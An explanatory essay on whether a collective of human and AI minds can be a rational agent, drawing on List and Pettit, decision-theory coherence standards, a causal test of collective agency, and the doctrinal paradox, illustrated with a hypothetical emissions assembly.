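# Whether a collective of human and artificial minds can act as a rational agent

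## What a rational agent is, and what a global decision-maker would be

Philosophers and economists have long asked whether a group can be a rational agent. Courts issue rulings, firms sign contracts and states go to war, and people speak of each as if it had beliefs and aims of its own, even when its members disagree. The same question arises for groups that include AI systems. In its broadest form, the question is whether all human and artificial minds could together hold beliefs and preferences coherent enough to count as those of a single decision-maker.

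A hypothetical assembly must set a yearly world limit on carbon dioxide emissions. Sixty of its members are people sent by governments, and the other forty are AI systems, each with a vote. After some weeks, the assembly announces a limit of 30 billion tonnes. One could attribute the decision to the 51 members who voted for the figure, to the chair who chose the order of the votes, or, if all forty AI systems run on one model and voted alike, to the company behind them. One could also say that the assembly itself decided, meaning literally that it believes higher emissions are dangerous, wants to avoid the danger, and acted. Assessing that literal claim requires an account of what it takes to believe, want and act, and a standard for whether a set of beliefs and wants is coherent.

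### The three parts of an agent

An agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its representations to promote its goals. This definition comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who wrote a book on group agency in 2011. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they treat each of the three conditions as necessary and all three together as sufficient. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives the example of going to the kitchen because he believes there is tea there and desires to drink some.

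In the assembly, the official forecast would be a representation, the treaty's temperature target would be a goal, and the power to issue emission permits would be the capacity to act. The assembly would need all three to count as an agent. A weather station represents its surroundings but has no goals, and a petition with a million signatures expresses a goal but cannot act on it.

List thinks that animals, robots, firms and states can all meet these conditions, which do not require emotions or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a narrower definition, in which an agent is usually an individual person who can deliberate and act. Whether groups really meet the conditions or only appear to is disputed.

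### Five standards of rationality

An agent need not be rational, since a person with contradictory beliefs is still an agent. Calling an agent rational means that its beliefs and preferences fit together by some stated standard. Five such standards matter for groups.

**Consistent and complete judgments.** A judgment is a yes-or-no view on a proposition. A set of judgments is consistent if all of them could be true at once, and complete if it answers every question on the agenda. A delegate's judgments are inconsistent if she accepts that the world will emit more than 30 billion tonnes this year, accepts that emissions above that level in any year will push warming past the treaty target, and denies that warming will pass the target. If she accepts the first two propositions but has no view on whether warming will pass the target, her judgments are consistent but incomplete.

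**Transitive preferences.** If an agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then transitivity requires it to like C at least as much as A. A delegate who prefers a limit of 20 billion tonnes to 30, and 30 to 40, should prefer 20 to 40. Theorists often add that preferences should be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, but this is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its ranking without breaking transitivity.

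**A rational agent's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.** No probability is negative, the probabilities of all the separate possibilities sum to 1, and the probability of a proposition is the total probability of the possibilities in which it is true. A delegate who is 75% confident that warming will pass the target must be 25% confident that it will not.

**Updating by Bayes' rule.** When evidence E arrives, the agent's new probability for a hypothesis H should be its old probability for H on the supposition of E:

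P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a delegate gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis H that the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide. A new measurement then gives a result E, which had a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. P(E) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the delegate's probability for H should rise to 0.12 / 0.28, or about 0.43. Nobody disputes the formula, which is a theorem. The standard is the further demand that the agent adopt the probability the formula gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* counts this demand and obedience to the probability rules as the two core norms of the Bayesian view.

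**Maximizing expected utility.** A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option *a* is the average of its utilities across the possible states of the world *s*, with each state's probability as its weight:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

The agent should choose an option for which this sum is highest. Suppose a strict limit has a utility of 60 for the delegate whatever the climate sensitivity is, while a loose limit has a utility of 90 if sensitivity is low and 0 if it is high. Before the measurement, the loose limit has the higher expected utility, 0.8 × 90 = 72 against 60. Afterwards its expected utility drops to about 51, so she should switch to the strict limit, even though her goals have not changed.

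Utilities can be derived from preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. On a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1, her utility for Bangkok is the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is three in four, Bangkok's utility is 0.75. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this works whenever preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms. Continuity requires that, for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two be exactly as good as it. Independence requires that a common component of two lotteries make no difference to which of them the agent prefers. The scale's zero and unit are still arbitrary, so one person's utility of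 60 can't be compared with another's. This doesn't matter for a lone traveller, but it is a problem for an assembly that wants to add its members' utilities together.

In 1954 Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known beforehand, and showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms behaves as if it had one probability function and one utility function. This is perhaps the most useful form of the standard for groups. If the assembly's preferences satisfied Savage's axioms, an observer could describe the hundred members together with one set of beliefs and one set of goals.

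Expected utility has its critics. Maurice Allais devised a well-known test in the 1950s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1 but prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4. The two choices differ only in the last column, where both options within each pair pay the same, so independence rules this pattern out. Yet the people who show it do not seem foolish; they put a special value on a sure thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists aversion to risk as one of four challenges to expected utility, along with infinite value, goods that resist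 comparison, and imprecise probabilities. It still calls expected utility the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends. Expected utility is a reasonable main yardstick for groups, though a group might fall short of it for respectable reasons.

### What incoherence costs

The usual argument that an agent's attitudes should fit together is that otherwise the agent ends up working against its own goals. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) compares this argument to knowing a corrupt tree by its fruit, because it condemns attitudes for the losses they lead to.

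*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better, so she pays the dean $20 to change the contract. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and she pays another $20. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason, and pays $20 again. She ends up with her original contract and has lost $60. An assembly with cyclic preferences among limits of 20, 30 and 40 billion tonnes could lose money in the same way, paying for new permits and power stations each time it changed the limit.

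Gustafsson admits that the standard version of this story is not very convincing. If the academic knows the dean's whole plan, she can reason backwards from its end. Once she held the associate contract, she would pay to swap it for the full professorship, so accepting the associate contract amounts to buying back the full professorship she was first offered. She prefers the assistant contract to that, so she stops after one trade. Gustafsson replies that other sequences of offers catch even people who look ahead. Groups may be more vulnerable than people who look ahead, because an assembly that votes on one proposal at a time, with nobody to plan the sequence, is rather like the academic who treats each offer as the last.

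Some philosophers reject transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Temkin argues that different features may stand out in different comparisons, such as speed between one pair of cars, safety between another and beauty between a third, so the three rankings together need not be transitive. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison does change the option, the change belongs in its description.

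The corresponding argument for probabilities uses bets, and a set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent gives a proposition a probability of 0.75 and its negation 0.30. It should then be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. If it buys both, it spends $105 and collects $100 either way, so it loses $5. Bruno de Finetti, who developed the argument in the 1930s, called degrees of belief that are open to such a loss "incoherent", according to the same entry.

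One objection is that somebody who hates gambling will refuse the bets however confident she is. Another is that losing money is a practical misfortune, which is an odd ground for calling a belief defective. One reply replaces monetary loss with inaccuracy, measured by adding up the squared distances between each probability and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Suppose an agent gives a proposition a probability of 0.75 and its negation 0.30. If the proposition is true, this pair scores 0.1525, and the coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275 scores about 0.1513. If it is false, the scores are 1.0525 and about 1.0513. The coherent pair is slightly closer to the truth in either case, so the incoherent agent has accepted needless error.

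### Coherent, accurate and good

A coherent agent can still be wrong. A delegate who is 99% sure that carbon dioxide has no effect on the climate, and 1% sure that it does, obeys the probability rules. If she started with a strong enough prejudice, she may also have updated by Bayes' rule at every step. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting point, while objective Bayesians also want it to be free of bias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, frequentist statisticians complain that the emphasis on coherence neglects reliability, meaning a low physical chance of error.

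An agent can be coherent without being good. An assembly that wanted as much warming as possible, and set its limits to match, could pass every test described so far. Decision theory provides only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "minimal account of rationality", which leaves aside whether the agent's desires are appropriate and its beliefs reasonable. List likewise separates agency from moral agency, which requires more.

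The standards are also ideals that no human being meets. They require probabilities exact to any number of decimal places, and certainty about every logical truth, including those nobody has yet proved. A fairer test of an assembly's rationality than perfection is whether it can come about as close to these ideals as a sensible person does, and whether something in the way groups form their views prevents this.

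### From many members to one attitude

A group forms its views by some procedure, formally called an aggregation rule. The rule is a function that assigns exactly one collective attitude to each possible combination of the members' attitudes. Social choice theory studies such rules. According to Endriss in *Judgment Aggregation*, the field aims for a collective decision that appropriately reflects the views of the group as a whole, and the information its theorists most often consider is preferences.

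Different rules can turn the same proposals into different decisions. If three members propose limits of 20, 30 and 55 billion tonnes, the median is 30 and the average is 35. "Adopt whatever the chair proposes" also counts as an aggregation rule, as does "always answer 30", which ignores every proposal. An aggregation rule need not produce coherent results or treat members fairly. Those are extra conditions, and much of the theory consists of proofs about which of these conditions a single rule can satisfy together.

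### One decision-maker for the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for an authority that nobody could ignore. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include preventing any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An assembly would not qualify if half the world ignored the limits it set, nor would a world government if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

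Under Bostrom's definition, the authority could be, for example, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no rival could thwart. He also includes cases with no government. Advanced cultures might all come to accept the same basic values, or a moral code might spread everywhere because its followers favour one another and penalize outsiders. Bostrom would count such a code as a singleton if it were detailed enough to coordinate behaviour toward goals across world society. Members of any of these singletons could still pursue quite different ends, as citizens of a liberal state do. He holds that singletons may be good, bad or neutral.

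Bostrom deliberately uses "agency" in a broad sense, so a singleton need not be a rational agent. A world republic could hold unchallenged power and still vote for emissions policy A over B, B over C, and C over A. Conversely, a small committee might be thoroughly coherent but control nothing outside itself, so supreme power and coherence need separate arguments.

The emissions assembly raises both issues, which break down into more manageable questions. Does the assembly itself have representations and goals, or is saying so shorthand for what its members think and want? When members with consistent judgments vote on connected questions, will the assembly's judgments be consistent? Can it rank the possible limits without going in a circle? It must also combine what its members believe with what they want, and a rule that works for each alone may not work for both together. Giving a central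 authority every decision might make the assembly coherent, but it raises the questions of whose attitudes the assembly would then express and what it would no longer learn from members who have to conform. The forty AI systems add a further complication if they are copies that make the same mistakes. Finally, what is true of a hundred members in one hall may not hold for a world of billions, where no outside power could correct the decision-maker's errors.

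## When a group counts as an agent

Most collections of people have no beliefs or goals of their own. If the emissions assembly does, it must be because of how its members relate to one another, so it helps to compare the assembly with looser groups.

A crowd of pedestrians in a town centre has no shared goal, though each person in it has a destination. In *Collective Wisdom*, List uses such a crowd as his example of a group too loosely connected to be an agent. To form collective judgments, a group needs some organizational structure, like those of courts and expert panels, such as a vote or a protocol for deliberation that ends in a joint declaration or report.

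People who share a plan come closer to being a group agent. Suppose a delegate faints on the stairs and four colleagues carry her to a taxi. Each intends that they carry her together, adjusts his grip to the others', and knows the others are doing the same. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), the philosopher Michael Bratman explains shared agency through such interlocking plans, without any group mind. The four carriers act together, but they have no collective view on anything except this task, and no procedure for forming one. Pettit (2023) holds that joint action alone does not make a group agent.

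Markets are harder to classify. Suppose two firms each emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, and the first firm holds the only permit. Stopping would cost the first firm $10 and the second $30. The first could stop emitting and sell its permit to the second for $20, leaving both better off. If the first firm's cost rises to $40, it will keep the permit and the second firm will stop instead. An observer could predict both outcomes by supposing that the market aims to keep the total cost down. Yet neither firm has that goal, and the market has no procedure for estimating the total cost or deciding whether it matters. Whether the market is an agent depends on whether predictable, goal-like behaviour is enough for agency.

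### The functional test

List and Pettit illustrate their three conditions with a small robot on a table among some cylinders. Whenever a cylinder falls over, the robot rolls across and sets it upright. A single instance could be luck, but if the robot does this wherever a cylinder falls, the best explanation is that it detects how the cylinders are positioned and aims to keep them upright. This is a functional account, because it defines a belief or a goal by what it does in the system, whatever the system is made of.

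In a group, the members and the rules that connect them take the place of the robot's sensors and motors. Peter French, an early defender of corporate agency, held that a corporation's members are connected by what he called its internal decision structure. As Fourie summarizes it, this structure consists of an organizational flow chart and a set of decision-making rules, which together turn individual people's intentions and acts into the corporation's decision.

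A group passes the functional test if its organization keeps its representations, goals and actions working together across a wide range of situations. If new measurements show that the oceans absorb less carbon dioxide than the assembly's scientists thought, the scientists should revise the official forecast, and the assembly should lower its limit or openly change its temperature target. If a court strikes down the permits, the assembly should look for another instrument. If twenty delegates retire, their successors should be able to carry on from the same forecast and target. An assembly that kept its limit at 30 billion tonnes whatever the forecast would have representations, but they would not guide its actions.

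To pass the test, a group must also be somewhat rational. If the assembly officially judged that 30 billion tonnes is a safe limit and also that it is not, its staff would have nothing definite to act on. Simple majority votes can produce such contradictions even when every member is consistent, so the assembly may need a more careful procedure.

There is no precise level of rationality that a group needs to count as an agent. A firm that copes well with new competitors but ignores every warning about its accounts is an agent in some respects and barely one in others. A group's written rules also may not describe how it works. An investigator who trusted the flow chart might conclude that an organization is well integrated when, in practice, three friends make all the decisions informally.

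### The behavioural test

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if an observer can predict its joint behaviour by treating it as rational and goal-directed, a test that needs no flow chart. Their main worry is that simple AI systems might inadvertently combine into an agent with goals that none of them has individually, but the definition also applies to people. They do not claim that it captures everything philosophers mean by agency.

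The method compares two models of the same situation:

1. The detailed model represents the members separately. It includes how each one makes decisions, what each one's utility depends on, and how their choices affect the world.
2. The simple model merges the members into one decision-maker with one utility function.
3. A pair of translations connects the two models. One turns the members' joint choices into a choice by the merged decision-maker. The other turns changes in the members or their surroundings into changes in the simple model.
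4. The investigator then changes something in the detailed model, works out what the members do, and translates the result. She also translates the change first and works out what the merged decision-maker does. The two answers should agree for every change that the translations cover.

If they agree, the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. The group is a collective agent if the merged decision-maker also responds rationally to its utility function in all circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use a standard called best response, under which a decision-maker picks whatever maximizes its expected utility given what everyone else is doing.

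The main way to test whether a group is an agent is to change its circumstances, or intervene, and see whether the same goal still predicts its behaviour. An observer might think that a crowd leaving a stadium and heading for the station wants to reach the station. If the police close the station, that theory no longer fits, because some people walk home, some look for a bus and others go to a bar, and no single goal predicts this mixture.

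Interventions also help to rule out trivial agents. Anything maximizes a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so a stone would count as an agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of deciding responds to some change elsewhere. They prove that merging members cannot create a non-trivial agent if no member's way of deciding responds to such changes. The proof requires some technical conditions on the translations, including one that prevents them from blurring the information on which the group acts.

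The main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains programs through reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are. The actor chooses an action, and its utility is the reward the critic predicts. Neither part maximizes the actual reward, but the whole system seems to pursue it.

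Some invented numbers show why. Action 0 leads to state 1 with a probability of 0.3, and action 1 leads there with a probability of 0.6. Otherwise the system ends up in state 0. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 0. An accurate critic gives these predictions:

Action 0: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Action 1: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The actor picks action 1, as would a single agent that wanted the reward itself. If an engineer swaps the rewards of the two states, the critic's predictions become 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to action 0, as the single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair's choice matches the single agent's for any such probabilities, so the pair passes the test.

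The system influences the state to get more reward, but a standard way of reading incentives off a causal diagram implies that neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to do so. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the pair could be viewed as a single agent, but did not explain why. The proof justifies this view, at least when the critic's predictions are exactly right. A half-trained critic would give the actor inaccurate predictions, and the single-agent model would then be only roughly correct.

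The actor and critic form an agent although their goals differ, but another of the paper's examples shows that two agents with the same goal can fail to form one. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. If both choose 1, each gets 2 points. If both choose 0, each gets 1 point, and if their choices differ, neither gets anything. If each picks its best response to the other's current choice, they can get stuck at 0, because either would lose a point by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1, so the pair fails the test. The pair passes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, because both then pick 1. Whether they count as an agent under this test therefore depends on how they reason about each other.

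### Five simulated countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also used their method to measure how closely a group comes to being an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Each country votes on its level of pollution, and each citizen has a utility function of this form:

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

Here q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. *a* sets how much the citizen gains from her country's pollution, *b* how quickly those gains diminish, and *d* how much the world total harms her. The researchers then lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

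In the detailed model, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium among all the citizens, where nobody could do better by changing only her own choice. The simple model replaces the citizens with five countries, each a single agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers trained it on 1,000 random sets of changes and tested it on 500 others.

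They compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report how much they value each outcome, the outcome with the highest total wins, and payments make honesty worthwhile. Suppose a high limit is worth $50 more to Ana than a low one, while the low limit is worth $20 more to Ben and $25 more to Carla. The high limit wins by $50 to $45, and Ana pays $45, the value the other two lose because of her vote. If the high limit were worth only $40 more to her, she could still win by exaggerating, but she would pay $45 for something worth $40.

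Under median voting, each country adopts the median of the pollution levels its citizens favour. Under a random dictator, each country sets its level using the utility function of one citizen picked by lottery. The error reported below is the average gap between predicted and actual pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline forecast always predicts the level from before preferences changed. For the random dictator, it uses the average over different draws.

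| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The 95.0% is less impressive than it looks, because the mechanism maximizes the sum of the citizens' utilities, and a sum of functions of this form has the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore knew beforehand that a country under this rule is exactly equivalent to one agent, and they used the case to check their method. The result for median voting is more informative, because the country came close to behaving as if it had a single utility function of this form, even though nothing guaranteed that it would.

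The random dictator's failure has more than one possible explanation. A country that takes its goals from a different person at every draw has no stable goals, which is a good reason to deny that it is one agent. But the neural network received only the changes in preferences, not the identity of the lottery winner. Any model with the same information would have struggled, whether or not it treated countries as agents.

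The researchers also did not test a fixed dictator, a single citizen who always decides. Treating that country as one agent should work very well, because the dictator's utility function already has the form that the simple model assumes. The test would then count the country as an agent, though one might doubt that the agency belonged to the group.

The simulation is also limited because the researchers preset the utility functions, drew their numbers from narrow ranges, and used one fixed population. Simulated citizens don't misunderstand the ballot or follow a party. Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say they prioritized simplicity over realism. The baseline is also easy to beat because it never responds to anything. A fairer comparison would be with a statistical model that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without attributing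 goals to countries. If that model did equally well, the accuracy could not be credited to the assumption that countries have goals.

The functional and behavioural tests can give different results for the same group. Jørgensen and colleagues list a market of buyers and sellers among the collections that people might intuitively treat as agents. The permit market described earlier would pass a test based on prediction, at least in simple conditions, but it would have trouble meeting List's requirement of a structure for forming collective judgments. One could call a price a representation of scarcity, but the market cannot check it against other judgments for contradictions. Pettit requires stricter evidence than the behavioural test does. In *How to Tell if a Group is an Agent*, he argues that in practice only direct or indirect interaction with a group can establish that it is an agent.

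### Are group agents useful fictions?

A sceptic can accept that treating some groups as agents is useful and still deny that they are agents. Manuel Velasquez argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. According to Fourie, he later added that only individual people, who have conscious minds, literally have beliefs and intentions. Others may describe a corporation as if it had them, as the law often does. This objection depends heavily on what a belief is. If beliefs require consciousness, an assembly without a consciousness of its own has none, and neither does the robot that sets cylinders upright. But the assembly could still have states that function as beliefs do, which is all that List and Pettit's definition requires.

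Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three forms of the sceptical view and rejects them all. On the first, "the assembly believes" is a metaphor, like "the sea is angry". On the second, the agency really belongs to some individual or set of individuals, so the assembly is a front for, say, its chair. On the third, social science could drop group agents from its theories and lose nothing.

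The metaphor view doesn't easily explain how groups keep and break promises. Pettit points out in *How to Tell if a Group is an Agent* that the group agents people recognize can all make contracts and commitments. A shipping company can't sue the sea, but it could sue the assembly for revoking permits it had promised to honour.

Pettit argues against the idea of a front by pointing to the contradictions that majority votes can produce. To keep the group's judgments consistent, the members may have to adopt a judgment as a group that most of them reject as individuals. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, concludes that groups with avowed purposes must apply the discipline of reason to the group as a whole, and that it is not enough for each member to be coherent. The assembly's position could then differ from the chair's, and even from the majority's.

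Moen has recently defended the claim that social science could do without group agents. He challenges List and Pettit's realism in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), and in another paper he denies that attributing agency to groups helps anyone predict or explain what they do. He thinks List and Pettit underestimate strategic interaction among members. Suppose a panel of three votes two to one that a reactor is unsafe, but one of the two believes it is safe and voted that way only to get it closed. By the time new evidence shows that the reactor is safe, the other member of the majority has been replaced by someone who also wants it closed. The panel reaches the same verdict as before, as an observer who knows the members would predict, whereas an observer who treats the panel as an agent with a belief about safety would expect it to change its mind.

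A realist can answer that this panel fails the functional test because its judgments do not respond to evidence. This protects the theory, but it means that groups full of strategic voters may seldom be agents. The simulation of the five countries helps the realist only modestly, because the rules that produced good predictions also removed much of the manipulation that Moen has in mind. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism uses payments to make honesty worthwhile. Under median voting, citizens gain nothing by misreporting their favourite level if they have only one and like other levels less the further they are from it. Whether it is useful to treat a group as an agent seems to depend on the group's rules. This gives some support to realism about well-designed groups, but very little to realism about groups in general.

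### Must a group be rational?

In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a review of List and Pettit's book, the economist Robert Sugden noted that the aggregation of judgments is central to their analysis. He questioned whether groups have to meet the standards of rationality that List and Pettit impose. James Buchanan had raised a similar objection in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954). He was replying to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had asked in 1951 whether any acceptable rule could turn individual preferences into a coherent ranking for society. Buchanan thought the demand for a coherent ranking was misplaced. He argued that calling a society rational or irrational treats it as a living being with ends of its own, when only individuals have ends.

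Buchanan went further and defended some of the inconsistency. If majorities shift, each policy is an experiment that a later majority can undo, so no majority can impose its will permanently. Suppose the assembly lowers its limit to 20 billion tonnes, raises it to 40, and then settles on 30 for a while. List and Pettit might see these changes as the failings of a badly organized agent, whereas Buchanan could see them as the result of a hundred members taking turns at getting their way.

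One reply is that members often need the group to be coherent so that they can pursue their own purposes. A power company will not build a plant that takes ten years to pay for itself if it expects the emissions limit to change every year. Holding contradictory policies at the same time is worse than changing policy. If the assembly issues permits for 40 billion tonnes and on the same day bans emissions above 20 billion, it makes both policies unworkable. These cases give practical support to Pettit's claim that a group with avowed purposes must impose reason on itself as a group.

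The reply works well for courts, firms and any assembly that has to carry out its own decisions. But Buchanan was writing about whole societies, and the reply does not show that a whole society should be an agent. Citizens may prefer to trade, argue and outvote one another without forming a single ranking. So List and Pettit's theory is best read as conditional. A group that wants to act as a single agent must meet some standards of rationality, but the theory gives no reason why every group should want to.

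### One point of view, whatever the number of bodies

Carol Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, ties agency to rationality even more closely. In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* (2017), she argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to rational unity. This is a commitment to resolve conflicts among one's beliefs, accept what follows from one's attitudes, and rank one's options and values transitively, in order to work out what it would be best to do, all things considered. People create this commitment through effort rather than being born with it, and nothing in nature requires its boundaries to match those of a human body.

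A person may therefore achieve unity across her whole life or only within separate parts of it. In the second case, one body contains several agents. Several people who deliberate from a single point of view are together one agent. Rovane concludes that a group agent is typically an individual agent rather than a collection of smaller agents who cooperate, and that the human beings who constitute it have usually given up some of their own unity to make it possible.

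A delegate might think the right limit is 20 billion tonnes and campaign for it in the evening. At work, she would still draft rules for the assembly's adopted limit of 30 billion, reasoning from the assembly's forecast and target. Most people would say she is one agent with two roles. On Rovane's account, her reasoning at work belongs to the assembly's point of view, and the rest belongs to an agent that is slightly less than a whole human being.

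The ordinary description seems to have an advantage here. The delegate knows about both projects and at some point has to decide whether to go on drafting or resign, and it is natural to think that a single person makes this decision with both projects in view. Rovane could reply that this decision also has to be based on some set of commitments, and that if the delegate weighs everything together at that moment, she has left the assembly's point of view and restored her own unity, which can lapse and return because it depends on effort.

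Rovane allows one possible exception to the loss of unity. Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined a political community whose only purpose is to protect the liberty and well-being of its citizens. Because it has no other aim, a citizen might identify completely with its common will. Rovane considers this a poor model for corporations, armies and orchestras, which often have aims well beyond those of their members.

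Her view conflicts with both tests. She denies that a functional account can capture a commitment, because people can be committed to something and still fail to act on it, so long as they criticize themselves for the failure. For the same reason, an observer who only predicts behaviour could wrongly conclude that someone who fails to act on a commitment never had one. This makes group agents in her sense difficult to identify. She claims only that human beings can form them, which she says would be true even if none had ever existed. She thinks that some of the groups philosophers discuss may qualify.

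## How consistent members produce an inconsistent group judgment

Even if each member of a group makes judgments that fit together, the group's majority judgments may not. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, held that if each judge acts consistently from case to case, so will the court. This is true when a court faces the same question twice, because judges who repeat their votes also repeat the majority, but it does not carry over to a court that faces several connected questions at once.

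Kornhauser and Sager also distinguished judgments from preferences. One person can prefer meat and another fish without either being mistaken, but if one judges that meat is healthier and the other that fish is, at least one of them is wrong. A court's findings about what happened are judgments in this sense, so if they contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

### Three judges and a contract

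Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, illustrated the difficulty with an invented lawsuit. A plaintiff accuses a defendant of breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if the two had a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
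| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge A thinks there was a valid contract but no breach. Judge B thinks the defendant did what the alleged contract forbade, but that the contract was invalid. Judge C thinks the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. The law requires both for liability, so A and B find the defendant not liable, and C finds the defendant liable. Each judge is consistent, yet by two votes to one on each question, the court finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable.

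The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability, and the defendant would go free. It could instead vote only on the two premises and apply the law to the results, and the defendant would have to pay. The conflict between these two methods is the doctrinal paradox. *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* (Mongin 2012) explains that there is a good argument for each. A vote on liability respects each judge's reasoning through to the verdict she would have reached alone. Voting on the premises ensures that the court's verdict, like each judge's own, rests on reasons the law allows. When Kornhauser and Sager (2004) returned to the example in *The Many as One*, they entered the court's view of liability in their table as "Y / N".

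Theorists usually date the paradox to the 1986 article, but Mongin traces it to Kornhauser's 1992 article and the joint article of 1993. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) mentions a similar example that Vacca published in 1921.

The contradiction arises because a different majority supports each answer. Judges A and C accept the contract, B and C accept the breach, and A and B reject liability. No judge belongs to all three majorities, so no judge holds all three of the court's answers.

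According to List, majority voting can produce an inconsistent group judgment when the agenda contains a "minimally inconsistent" set of three or more propositions, which cannot all be true together although any smaller selection from them could be. The court's three findings are such a set. Two propositions are not enough, because if they contradicted each other and each had a majority, at least one person would have accepted both and contradicted herself.

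Making the group larger does not prevent the inconsistency. Suppose the emissions assembly will adopt a limit of 30 billion tonnes if and only if the limit would meet the temperature target and the world economy could bear it. If 34 members accept both premises, 33 accept only the first and 33 accept only the second, the assembly accepts each premise by 67 votes to 33 but rejects the limit by 66 to 34.

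### From the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma

Pettit argued that any group that gives reasons for its decisions can run into this problem. In one of his examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. Each will vote for the sacrifice only if she thinks the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If there are three employees, and each rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, every point has a majority of two to one. A company that voted on each point separately would therefore make the sacrifice, even though every employee opposes it.

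Groups that never vote on their reasons can still run into the problem over time. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Unless the party is willing to borrow, its earlier votes commit it to those cuts, but a different majority may oppose them.

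Besides using the two methods in the doctrinal paradox, such a group can keep its verdict on the conclusion and give up a premise. The three judges could reason that the defendant did the forbidden act but is not liable, so the contract must have been invalid. This would be odd in a court, where liability is supposed to follow from the premises, but a political party that refuses to cut spending may sensibly reconsider its tax cut.

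Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma because he thinks it is a hard choice rather than a strict paradox. A group must either follow its members' views on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule its members.

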